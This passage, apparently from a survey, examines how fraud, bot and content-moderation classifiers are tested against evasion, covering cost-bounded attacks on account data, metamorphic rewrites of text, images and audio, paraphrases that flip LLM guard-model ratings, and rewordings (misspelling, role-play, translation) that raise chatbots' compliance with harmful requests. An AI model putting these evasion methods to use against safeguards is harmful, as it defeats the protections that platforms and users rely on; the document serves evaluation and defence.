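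In robustness evaluations for images, a small distance between the original and the altered image is a proxy for a change people can't see. If no pixel changes by more than one or two brightness levels out of 256, people see the same picture, so the true label stays the same and the classifier should give the same answer.

Account data have no equivalent standard for when a change is too small to notice. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a payment-fraud detector that uses a transaction's amount and the type of phone that sent it. It is unclear whether going from $200 to $201 would be imperceptible, or how far an Android phone is from an iPhone. A fraudster also has no reason to avoid a large change if it works.

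Putting all features on the same scale doesn't account for how hard each one is to change. Suppose the standard deviation is 5,000 for tweets and 500 days for account age. After rescaling, 5,000 extra tweets and 500 extra days are the same distance from the original account. But a program can post the tweets, while the owner can only wait for the account to age or buy an older one.

### The toy account under a distance limit

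The toy account starts with none of the three features (age, posts and a photo). It needs two to pass, and its owner can't change the age. The table shows the result of a distance test that limits how many features may change.

| Features that may change | Combinations within range | Cleared | Cleared and open to the owner | Result of the distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Robust |
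| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | Not robust |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | Not robust |

If the test allows only one change, it misses that the owner can get the account through by adding both posts and a photo. If it allows two, it gets the right answer but might report a combination the owner can't achieve, such as making the account old and adding a photo.

A distance test can also make the opposite error. The stricter classifier requires all three features, so it is secure against an owner who can't buy an old account, but a distance test with a limit of three would still report a successful attack.

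### The two approaches compared

| | Distance-bounded test | Responsiveness test |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that count | All those within a fixed distance, even impossible ones | All those in the interaction model, however large |
| True label | Assumed to stay the same because the change is small | Stays the same only if the tester leaves out actions that alter it |
| Result for each case | Whether the search found a change that flips the decision | The share of permitted changes that flip it |
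| If the tester finds no successful change | A better search might find one | The share is below a stated threshold, with a known risk of error |
| A flipped decision is | A failure | A failure in moderation, but often welcome in lending |

The difference between a worst case and a share matters even when an action's outcome is uncertain. In the earlier follow-back example, responsiveness was 15% because half of the draws involved no action. An adversary would always choose to follow people, which works 30% of the time, so 30% is the more relevant figure for security.

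Failing to find a successful attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better search might have found one. Some methods instead prove that no change within the distance limit can succeed. Chen and colleagues enforce a related guarantee, the small-neighborhood rule, on their spam classifiers, but it limits how much the score can change and does not prevent the decision from changing.

When there are several plausible interaction models, how to combine their results depends on whether a flipped decision is welcome. Cheon and colleagues recommend that a test for gaming certify a flag only if it is unresponsive under every model. In lending, a single model under which an applicant seems unable to get approved is reason for concern, once the tester has corrected for the number of tests.

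### Replacing distance with cost and profit

Kireev and colleagues keep the search for a single successful change but limit it by what the adversary would pay. They define two objectives:

- **Cost-bounded:** find a permitted x′ that flips the decision, with c(x, x′) ≤ ε. The limit ε is now a budget, such as $1,000.
- **Utility-bounded:** find a permitted x′ that flips the decision, with g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ. Here g is what the adversary gains from success, and τ is the smallest profit they will accept.

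If the gain doesn't depend on the changes, the utility-bounded objective amounts to giving each account its own budget of g(x) − τ. An adversary who wants a profit of at least $50 would spend up to $250 on an account worth $300 and nothing on an account worth $40.

Unlike a distance, a cost can be higher for raising a feature than for lowering it, and it can be assigned to a switch between two categories that have no natural distance between them. Kireev and colleagues assume that the total cost is the sum of the costs for each feature.

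The search treats every permitted combination of feature values as a point and links points that differ in one feature. It starts at the account's current values and repeatedly moves to the linked point that shifts the classifier's score furthest towards the desired decision per dollar. It stops when the decision flips or no affordable move is left. For continuous features, it tries only a limited set of values. It requires access to the model's score but not its inner workings.

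This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best next step without planning ahead, so it can miss a solution or find one that costs more than necessary. If a classifier's score moves only after two changes are both made, the search has nothing to guide its first step. On a set of card transactions, Kireev and colleagues compared greedy search with a slower method that always finds the cheapest successful change among the values it considers. The greedy search typically found a solution at the minimum cost, but its average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, and in a few cases its cost was more than 100 times the minimum.

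### Results on Twitter accounts

Kireev and colleagues ran the search on the Gilani-2017 accounts against three types of model: logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network TabNet. Each success rate below is a share of the test accounts that the model had classified correctly, averaged over the three models.

| Most the adversary will spend on an account | Success rate |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80.2% |
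| $10,000 | 85.4% |
| No limit | 87.0% |
| The account's own value | 21.6% |

The last row is the utility-bounded attack with τ = 0, where the adversary only has to break even. Valuing an account by its number of followers in effect makes each follower worth $1. The models are the same in every row, so whether they look badly exposed or mostly secure depends on what an account is worth to its owner.

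A budget of $1,000 per account is generous. Chen and colleagues found that the average asking price for a whole account with an ordinary-length name was less than a third of that, and someone with 15,000 bots would need $15 million. If the prices are right, the break-even figure is probably more realistic for large bot networks.

Those prices are only rough estimates:

| Feature | Price of a change |
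|---|---|
| Likes per tweet | $0.025 |
| Retweets per tweet | $0.025 |
| Number of tweets | $2 |
| Number of replies | $2 |

These are presumably prices per unit. If they were flat fees, changing all four features would cost $4.05 and the $1,000 limit would make no difference. But the first two features are averages, so if one like costs $0.025, raising the average by one on an account with 1,000 tweets costs $25. On the other hand, $2 is far too much for a tweet that a program can post almost for free. Lower prices for tweets and replies could raise the break-even success rate well above 21.6%. The list also has no price for account age, although the main text describes age as something the adversary can buy.

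With a budget of $1,000, a version of the search that scored its options slightly differently succeeded on 80.4% of accounts, so it must have found successful changes that the main version missed.

Kireev and colleagues also tested the simplest defence, hiding every changeable feature from the model. Accuracy fell only from 0.775 to 0.773, so they saw no room for a better defence and tested no others on this dataset. Cheon and colleagues experimented on the same accounts and found that a model limited to fixed features did little better than guessing. The two studies used different models and measures, but their results probably differ mainly because they hid different features. The price list covers four of the 19 features that Kireev and colleagues used, while Cheon and colleagues treated more than half of their 20 as changeable. Hiding changeable features therefore loses little accuracy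 only if the adversary can change very little.

### Training against a budget

Kireev and colleagues used adversarial training for the other two datasets, the card transactions and a set of home-loan applications. This method alters each training example in the most damaging way it can find within the budget, then adjusts the model to classify the altered version correctly.

The greedy search is too slow for this because it can need thousands of queries for one example. They therefore used projected gradient descent on a convex relaxation of the permitted changes, in which half a switch between two categories costs half as much as a full switch. The relaxed costs never exceed the real ones, so the relaxed set includes every real change within the budget.

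Cheon and colleagues got misleading results from a relaxation because the impossible changes it adds can lower the share of changes that succeed. In adversarial training, adding impossible changes can only make the worst case worse. The model may lose accuracy by guarding against them, but the relaxation doesn't exclude any real changes.

The defence worked when the budget used in training matched the adversary's. A model trained against a small budget gave little protection from an adversary with a much larger one. Using the same budget for every training example also did little to stop profit-seeking adversaries on the loan data, and in some settings it increased their profit. Using a separate budget for each example worked better. Even a version that guarded only against profits above $1 million cut the attack's success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

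This suggests that a platform should give extra protection to flags on the accounts that are worth the most to their owners. The platform would have to know what those accounts are worth, and Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the need to estimate the adversary's costs, budget and gains.

### Building the constraints into the search

Later work has concentrated on attacks that obey the constraints of the data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, sorts these constraints into limits on which features can change, what form each feature can take, and how features relate to each other. It found 13 studies that handle all three types. In 14 studies, the researchers wrote the constraints by hand from their knowledge of the subject.

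*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts constraints from the data automatically. On a bank-marketing dataset, 88.3% of genuine records satisfied the chosen constraints, which also caught 75.1% of the records that the researchers had deliberately made impossible. The method could save a platform some work, but its constraints describe which records can exist, not which changes a particular user can make. For example, they would allow a new account to become an old one overnight, because old accounts exist.

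Their successful attacks on neural networks changed an average of 15–30% of the features, or roughly two to four in datasets of this size. A test that changed only one feature would have missed many of these attacks, as it did with the toy account.

The constraints have to apply during the search. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked the same neural network with the same distance limit but handled the constraints in three ways. The table gives the number of valid records whose decision the attack flipped, averaged over three runs.

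| How the attack treated the rules | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS card transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them, with invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repaired the record after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repaired the record and changed only features under the adversary's control | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

Because the attack had been trying impossible records, the first row alone would give the misleading impression that both models were secure.

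For the loans, the count rose from the second row to the third, even though every change allowed in the third row was also allowed in the second. The second attack must therefore have missed at least 760 valid changes. For the card transactions, the count fell sharply because most of the successful changes had involved features that a fraudster doesn't control. These counts include flips in both directions, whereas a moderation test should count only flagged cases that become cleared.

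Zeng and colleagues also found that discarding invalid records can reverse the ranking of models. On the card transactions, the neural network ranked first of three models under the unrestricted attack, but last after the researchers discarded invalid records. They describe their distance limit as a first stress test and recommend that future work use costs and profits.

Averaging over attacks can also hide a classifier's weakness to the most effective ones. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, scored a network-intrusion classifier from 0 (not robust) to 100. With attacks adapted to the data, its average score was 65, but its score against the most effective attacks was 13. One method had failed on every record, which raised the average. An adversary would use the method that works, so the worst-case score is the one that matters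 for security.

With the unadapted attacks, the same classifier scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. One of these attacks flipped 81.8% of decisions, but it used impossible values, such as up to 247,739 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. The scoring method reasonably gave almost no weight to such changes, but the resulting high score showed only that the attacks were unsuitable. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake it for evidence of robustness.

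Ordinary accuracy does not show how robust a classifier is to attack. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared neural networks on several tasks, including detecting phishing links. Two of the networks had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered links, 93.6% and 93.3%, but under a constrained attack their accuracy fell to 8.9% and 58.0%, respectively. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose to 56.7% and 90.0%, and accuracy on unaltered links also rose slightly. Among models without adversarial training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relationship between robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints and robustness to attacks that obeyed them.

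### The objection from determined adversaries

The main objection to measuring the share of changes that succeed is that an adversary needs only one success. If a flag has a responsiveness of 5%, an adversary trying random changes needs 20 tries on average to succeed, and has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 tries (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95).

Fifty-nine is also the smallest sample that can certify a flag at a 5% threshold, because the calculation is the same, so a tester who uses that minimum has tried about as hard as an adversary who guesses 59 times.

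A guided search can be far quicker than trying combinations at random. Suppose a user can switch 20 yes/no features on or off, and the classifier clears the account only if all 20 are on. One combination in 1,048,576 works, so the responsiveness is about 0.0001%. But if the user can see the score, and it improves each time they switch on a feature, they can get the account cleared in 20 steps. If they can't see the score but guess that all 20 features make an account look genuine, they might succeed on the first try.

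One reply is to look for even a single cleared point, which would prove that the flag can be gamed. Cheon and colleagues call this falsification and treat it as a test with a threshold of zero. If an exhaustive check or a proof shows that no such point exists, the objection fails completely, provided the action set is right. A sample can't show this, and an exhaustive check is often too large to run.

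When a sample contains no cleared points, Cheon and colleagues suggest testing with a much smaller threshold, such as 0.1%. That takes at least 2,995 draws, about as many tries as someone guessing at random would need for a 95% chance of success. The test protects well against blind guessing but does little against a guided search, since the flag in the 20-feature example would pass it almost every time.

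A platform can also limit how many tries a user gets, for instance by suspending an account after repeated violations. To keep the chance of at least one success in m random tries at or below 5%, responsiveness must be no higher than 1 − 0.95^(1/m). For 10 tries this is about 0.5%, and certifying it takes at least 585 draws. But the limit has to apply to operators, not just accounts. Someone with 1,000 flagged bots who makes one random change to each would get about 50 of them cleared at a responsiveness of 5%, and could then copy the changes that worked.

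The last reply is that each try costs money. If a try costs $2 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $40 on average, which would deter anyone who values a clearance at less than $40. This argument is weak for changes that a program can make for free, and it assumes that the adversary guesses at random. The utility-bounded attack handles costs better because it counts the cost of the change that the search found, not the cost of failed guesses.

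Only falsification fully answers the objection. Low responsiveness shows that users are unlikely to clear a flag by accident or by uninformed experiment. This is useful to know about casual spammers, but someone who studies the classifier may still be able to clear the flag.

### Choosing a test

A platform worried about deliberate evasion should start with an exact check where one is feasible. Feasible cases include classifiers with few reachable points, linear models and small collections of decision trees. For larger problems, the platform should run several searches with the constraints built in and count a flag as gameable if any search succeeds.

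Sampling is a good next step for the flags that remain. Random draws aren't guided by the score, so they can reveal weaknesses that a guided search misses. Sampling also suits outcomes that depend on chance, as follower counts do, but the tester should then estimate the probability of success separately for each promising action.

Limits based on cost or profit are worth adding if the platform has evidence about prices. The platform should also report the results without those limits, so that readers can see how much of the apparent security comes from the assumed prices.

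In lending, an exhaustive check is the best way to show that an applicant has no route to approval. Responsiveness adds useful information when a route exists, because applicants may not know which changes would help, and a route that almost nobody would find is of little use to them.

Distance limits are most useful for images and audio, where a small enough change is imperceptible. For account data, they can give a rough comparison of how sensitive models are, but they don't measure how many flags users could remove.

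## Controlled tests on text, images and audio

An account in the twitterbot data is a row of 20 numbers, so a tester can write down how each number may change. Posts are harder to test because a classifier receives them as word fragments, pixels or sound, which users can alter in countless ways while a person still gets the same message. The tester therefore needs a list of permitted rewrites, such as changes to spelling, wording or layout, instead of constraints on features.

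Each rewrite has to keep the original meaning. If a reworded advertisement no longer advertises anything, getting it past the classifier doesn't count as manipulation. A program can easily check that an account's age hasn't fallen, but it can't reliably tell whether a reworded threat is still a threat, so people have to check at least a sample of the rewrites.

### Metamorphic testing

Most of these tests use metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the outputs before and after. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication. For two inputs it is

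R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In moderation, R_in could mean "x₂ is a rewrite of x₁ with the same meaning", and R_out would then mean "the classifier gives both posts the same decision". If R_in holds and R_out doesn't, at least one of the decisions must be wrong, so the tester can detect an error without a label for either post.

However, a classifier that makes the same mistake on both versions will pass the test. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests of three language models on tasks other than moderation. In about 27% of cases, the model satisfied the relation being tested even though its original answer was wrong. Moderation studies can avoid this problem by starting only with harmful posts that the classifier flags.

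Faulty rewrites can cause false alarms, because if a rewrite changes the meaning, the new decision may be correct. Cho and colleagues checked 967 apparent errors by hand and judged 62% of them real. Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of the rest. The share of real errors may be different in moderation, where the only outputs are "flagged" and "cleared" and the tester can compare them without error.

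Using a model to check the meaning saves labour but doesn't remove the problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that an automatic similarity score becomes part of the test's standard for judging answers, so its mistakes become mistakes in the test.

### A list of changes drawn from real messages

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) based their list of changes on what users actually do. They drew 2,000 English and Chinese messages from public datasets, and three annotators judged whether each message was toxic and whether its author had altered it on purpose to get past moderation. By majority vote, the annotators judged 1,476 messages toxic and 121 of those deliberately altered. The team used these 121 to derive eleven kinds of change, which affect characters, words or the whole message.

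A program then applied the changes to abusive, pornographic and spam messages. Two annotators rated 1,100 of the results from 1 to 5, without seeing the originals alongside. The average score was 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. These averages are good, but they could hide a minority of messages that had lost their meaning. If a classifier cleared one of those messages, it would count as an error, because the error rates cover all the altered messages.

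The team tested moderation services from Google, Baidu and Huawei, and two research models. For each system, they used only messages that it had flagged in their original form, which for Google meant 1,306 of 1,633 abusive messages. The error rate is the share of altered messages that the system cleared. The table gives the error rates for abusive messages, with a range where a class contains several kinds of change.

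| System | Changes to characters | Changes to words | Change to the whole message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 19.4–72.7% | 57.7–83.9% | 41.7% |
| Baidu | 0.0–28.0% | 0.0–38.0% | 24.7% |
| Huawei | 2.2–75.9% | 0.0–77.4% | 0.0% |
| Research model | 53.1–91.2% | 84.1–88.9% | 4.6% |

The table omits one change to characters that caused no errors in any system.

The paper's abstract reports error rates of up to 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. Each figure is a system's worst result for one kind of change and one kind of content (abuse for Google, spam for the other two). Baidu's worst rate is slightly higher in the detailed results, at 52.2%. These figures describe the services as they were in 2023 and may not apply to current versions.

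Wang and colleagues suggest that the commercial services did better than the research models because they use rules to clean up unusual characters before classification. The rates were much lower when the program changed only half of the words it had selected in each message.

### Images and audio

Two later studies with the same first author applied this method to other media. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covers toxic text inside images, such as screenshots. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers speech, with changes to either the sound signal or the way the words are spoken.

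| | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 2,000 messages | 5,000 images | 2,000 clips |
| Altered items behind the list of changes | 121 | 240 | 1,603 |
| Kinds of change | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| Commercial services tested | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Average toxicity rating after the change (out of 5) | 4.51 | 4.46 | 4.91 |
| Error rates of commercial services, by kind of change | 0–83.9% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
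| Error rates of a research model before retraining | 12.0–81.4% | 44–100% | 20–100% |
| Error rates of that model after retraining | 0–5.9% | 4–36% | 0–40% |

In the image study, some of the most effective changes were rare in practice. One kind of change appeared in 46.3% of the altered images, while seven of the 21 kinds appeared in only one image each. Google's service had an average error rate of 56% on abusive text across the 21 kinds. Weighted by how often users made each change, the average is about 35%. This lower figure is a better guide to the evasion that platforms already see, but the worst rates matter more against a determined user.

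Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that one of the changes makes the text so hard to read that people have to reverse it with editing software. A harmful post changed this way may get past the classifier but will reach fewer people.

The five audio services had average error rates of 38.6%, 18.3%, 35.1%, 16.7% and 51.1%. These figures are described as maximums in the abstract but as averages over the different changes in the results section. The researchers infer that most of the services transcribe speech and then classify the text. If so, some errors come from the transcription, and a better text classifier wouldn't fix them.

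### Retraining, and changes outside the list

All three studies retrained a research model on altered items. In the text study, retraining on 300 altered messages that the model had missed brought every error rate below 6%, while accuracy on ordinary messages fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. But Wang and colleagues tested the retrained model on the same kinds of change it had been trained on, so the results show that a model can learn a known list of changes. That is useful for a platform that keeps its list up to date.

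If every altered message in the retraining data is toxic, the classifier may learn to treat the alteration itself as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless posts with typing errors. In the audio study, Wang and colleagues included altered harmless clips in the retraining data, but the highest error rate on such clips still rose from 5% to 10%.

A metamorphic test can prove that a failure exists and measure how often it occurs for a given list of changes, but it can't show that a classifier is safe against changes outside that list. The audio study gives some idea of how much a list can miss. The listed changes produced an error rate of 57.2% on the English research model, while projected gradient descent, which uses the model's inner workings, reached 90.5%.

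In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether training carries over to new kinds of rewrite. They studied six open guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Of the answers that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Less than 1% of the answers it had confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. A language model both wrote most of the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning enough to justify a different rating.

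The researchers then trained each model to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. This cut the average rate of changed decisions from 28–51% to 7–25%, depending on the model. On styles of writing that were not in the training data, the benefit was smaller and came with a cost:

| Larger version of each model | Unsafe answers with a changed decision, before and after training | Safe answers with a changed decision, before and after training |
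|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 58.3% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian | 20.0% → 16.7% | 18.9% → 26.9% |

A classifier can also be consistent without being useful. When Pinneri and Louizos trained the models towards the plain average score of each set of paraphrases, decisions changed less often between paraphrases, partly because the models had shifted towards rating everything safe. This shift reduced their accuracy.

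### Functional test suites

A classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score in the main tests of all three metamorphic studies, because those tests count only missed harmful items as errors. Functional test suites guard against this by including harmless posts that resemble harmful ones. The best-known suite, HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021), contains 3,728 short English messages, divided into 29 tests of specific abilities. One test might check whether a classifier still flags hate speech with altered spelling, and another whether it clears a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

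The HateCheck results in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) show why a platform needs to test for both missed hate speech and wrongly flagged posts. The language model Llama-3 missed fewer than 8% of the hateful messages in every test of altered spelling, while Mistral missed up to 33%. But Llama-3 also wrongly flagged 94% of the posts that quoted hate speech to oppose it, compared with 77% for Mistral. Llama-3 may therefore catch altered spellings partly because it flags too much.

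*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the suite to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and checked each test message more strictly than the metamorphic studies did. Three native speakers reviewed each of 16,415 messages, and the team kept a message only if all three agreed with the intended label and found nothing wrong with its wording. About 17% of the messages failed. If 17% of the rewrites in a metamorphic test were faulty, most of the errors in a 20% error rate could be false alarms.

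The approach has also spread beyond text. *FBHM* (2026) applies functional testing to hateful memes and the models that classify them.

### Moderators built on language models

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current language models in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.953. They then took 325 hateful sentence templates, each with a gap for the name of a group, and filled the gap with each of seven groups in turn. This is also a metamorphic test because, although changing the group changes the sentence's meaning, the sentence is still hateful.

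Changing the group that a statement was about changed the decision for between 0.9% and 10.5% of the templates, depending on the model. Two models' miss rates for hate against women were 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points above their average for the same statements about the other six groups.

The models' written explanations suggest that they miss more hate against women because they less often treat women as a targeted group. In 22 of the 30 templates where one model missed hate against women, its explanation described the statement as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited group membership when the same sentence named another group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt didn't close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its decision, so the error rates are stronger evidence.

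Few abusers would choose a different target just to get past a classifier, so this is mainly a problem because the classifier protects some targets less than others. But it also shows that a model can score above 0.95 overall and still be unreliable when one word changes.

*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests evasion more directly by comparing the decisions of 12 language-model moderators on original Chinese texts and on versions with visually altered characters. Accuracy was on average 5.0 percentage points lower on the altered versions. This drop isn't comparable to the much higher worst-case figures in the 2023 text study, which are error rates for the most damaging changes.

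### Switching off parts of a toxicity classifier

Most of these studies treat the classifier as a black box, but in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of a model that make it vulnerable. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxicity in comments written by people (the Jigsaw dataset) and machine-written statements about minority groups (the ToxiGen dataset). Each model has 144 attention heads, components that combine information from different words.

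An automated attack with access to the models' inner workings replaced words in 7,400 test items. It succeeded on 32.6% to 69.1% of the items, depending on the model and dataset. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 78–86% to about 0.2% or less, but the lower figure appears to cover only items where the attack succeeded. The success rates are therefore a better measure of the models' vulnerability.

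The researchers then switched off one head at a time by replacing its output with zeros. The table shows the effect of the most useful head in each case.

| Model and dataset | Items the attack succeeded on | Accuracy regained on those items with one head off |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 67.9% | 50.5 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 32.6% | 70.4 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | 23.6 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | 23.5 points |

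Switching off two heads cost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments, which looks like a cheap and effective defence.

The Jigsaw results, however, provide little evidence about evasion. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw test comments were toxic, and the attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026. At least 4,443 of these, or 88%, must therefore have been harmless comments that the model wrongly flagged after the change. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the most important heads in the Jigsaw models mainly detect toxicity, so switching them off makes the models flag fewer comments. This would correct many of the false alarms without making it harder for toxic comments to get through.

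A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would be right about at least 88% of those altered comments and 92% of the ordinary ones. The drop on ordinary comments is small partly because so few of them are toxic. When half the test comments were toxic, switching off a single head lowered BERT's score by 5.0 points and RoBERTa's by 11.6.

ToxiGen gives a fairer test because about half of its items are toxic. On this dataset, retraining on altered examples worked better than switching off two heads. It raised accuracy on altered items to 45.3% for BERT and 58.9% for RoBERTa, compared with 29.1% and 29.8%. In Llama Guard 2, a much larger model, switching off one head regained 37.3 points on ToxiGen, but the researchers have not yet measured how much this reduces performance on ordinary text.

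The benefit varied widely between demographic groups. With two heads turned off, BERT regained 49.7 points on altered Jigsaw comments about Black people and 57.5 points on those about white people. The largest gain, 100 points, was for comments about people with intellectual or learning disabilities, but there were fewer than 30 of these. On ToxiGen, the gain ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans. These figures measure how well the repair works for each group. A platform would need the attack's success rate for each group to find out which groups are most exposed to it.

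### When rewording changes the ranking

A platform that compares classifiers only on unaltered posts may choose one that performs badly once users start rewording their posts. Cheon and colleagues found this problem in a related task, when they tested whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. The tester in that task faces the same choice between models.

Researchers compared language models, including OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on a fixed set of harmful requests. They then made four altered versions of the requests: one with misspellings, one using role-play, and translations into two other languages. The table shows how often each model complied.

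| Version of the requests | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7% | 27.7% |
| Misspelled | 54.4% | 25.8% |
| Role-play | 12.7% | 27.1% |
| Chinese | 54.4% | 29.6% |
| French | 55.7% | 29.6% |

Cheon and colleagues used their hypothesis test to check whether compliance stayed below 40% under four kinds of rewording. Llama passed for all four. OLMo passed only for role-play, though it had looked like the safest of the four models because it had the lowest compliance rate on the original requests.

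## Audits of deployed moderation systems

An outside auditor can post test messages on a platform from their own accounts, or pay for access to a moderation service, and record which items the system flags. Some systems also return a score or a category. The auditor normally can't see the features of users' accounts, what a human reviewer decides later, or whether the company changed the model during the test.

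A live platform may combine a list of banned words, a classifier and rules about suspicious accounts, so an auditor who sees a message disappear may not know which part removed it. If the model changed during the test, two versions of a message could get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their wording. Resending a fixed set of messages at intervals is a simple check for such changes.

### Twitch's AutoMod

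Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a text chat. Its AutoMod tool keeps unwanted messages out of the chat and shows them to the channel's moderators. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) looked for a system they could test without exposing other users to hateful messages. They surveyed the 43 largest platforms for user-generated content, and only Twitch and Reddit allowed this and had advanced moderation tools.

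The team set up isolated channels and ran three programs. One posted the test messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and the third recorded those that AutoMod removed and the reasons for removal. The team turned on all the filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting and sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets.

| Dataset | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages removed |
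|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real comments, mostly without slurs) | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

To find out what AutoMod relied on, the researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur. They replaced the name of the group in each message with a slur for that group, and AutoMod removed all 110.

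The same pairs are examples of gaming if the version with the slur is treated as the original. Replacing the slur with the group's ordinary name clears all the flagged messages, although they are still hateful. This doesn't show how often the change would work in general, because the researchers chose messages that AutoMod had already missed without the slur.

In a more direct test of evasion, a language model altered 50 sensitive phrases in six ways meant to preserve their meaning, including small changes to spelling and punctuation. AutoMod caught all the original phrases, but for some kinds of change it caught only 4% of the altered ones. It still caught certain very common slurs after five of the six kinds of change.

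AutoMod's reliance on particular words also led it to remove harmless messages. The team generated educational and supportive statements containing sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod removed 89.5% of the statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

The order of the messages did not affect which ones AutoMod removed. It removed 35 of 100 hateful messages, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones, so it seems to classify each message separately. This helps a tester, because earlier queries don't affect later ones, but it is a weakness if users can spread their meaning over several messages.

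Twitch repeatedly banned the test accounts, so Shukla and colleagues had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the work. Some messages appeared in neither the chat nor AutoMod's records. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the team suspects that a separate word list caught them before they reached AutoMod.

### Five commercial moderation services

Websites that don't build their own classifiers can send posts to a moderation service and get back a score. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of these services with more than five million queries in 2024. The table gives the services' error rates on Civil Comments, a dataset of fairly long comments with explicit hate, and on SBIC, where much of the hate is implicit.

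| Service | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
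| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

All five missed a larger share of the hateful posts in SBIC. AutoMod's miss rate on that dataset was even higher, at 81%, although the two teams selected their test items differently.

Google's service missed the fewest hateful posts on both datasets, but only because it flagged so many posts. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. A classifier that flags nearly everything would be hard to evade but of little use, because it would also flag most harmless posts.

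These error rates also depend on the threshold for flagging. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.829, yet it flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. With a lower threshold, it would have caught more of the hateful ones. Two websites that use the same service with different thresholds could therefore have quite different shares of gameable flags.

To see what the services relied on, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the names of minority groups with those of majority groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Most minority groups' names raised the score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people, and sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term.

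This reliance harms people who mention their own identity, and it may also help abusers, who can remove one of the classifier's main cues by referring to a group indirectly. In a sample of 1,086 missed posts, the researchers attributed between 8% and 15% of each service's misses to unusual or indirect names for the target.

Jigsaw, the Google sister company that runs Perspective, will close it on December 31, 2026, and won't help users move to another service, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective part of this audit. Older studies will also be harder to check, because researchers have often used Perspective's scores as a standard measure of toxicity.

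### How Roblox users respond to a block

The Twitch and commercial audits used test items that researchers had chosen. Chat on the gaming platform Roblox provides evidence of what real users do when a filter masks their words. The filter replaces words it flags with hash marks before other players see the message, so recordings of the chat show which messages the filter masked and what their senders wrote next.

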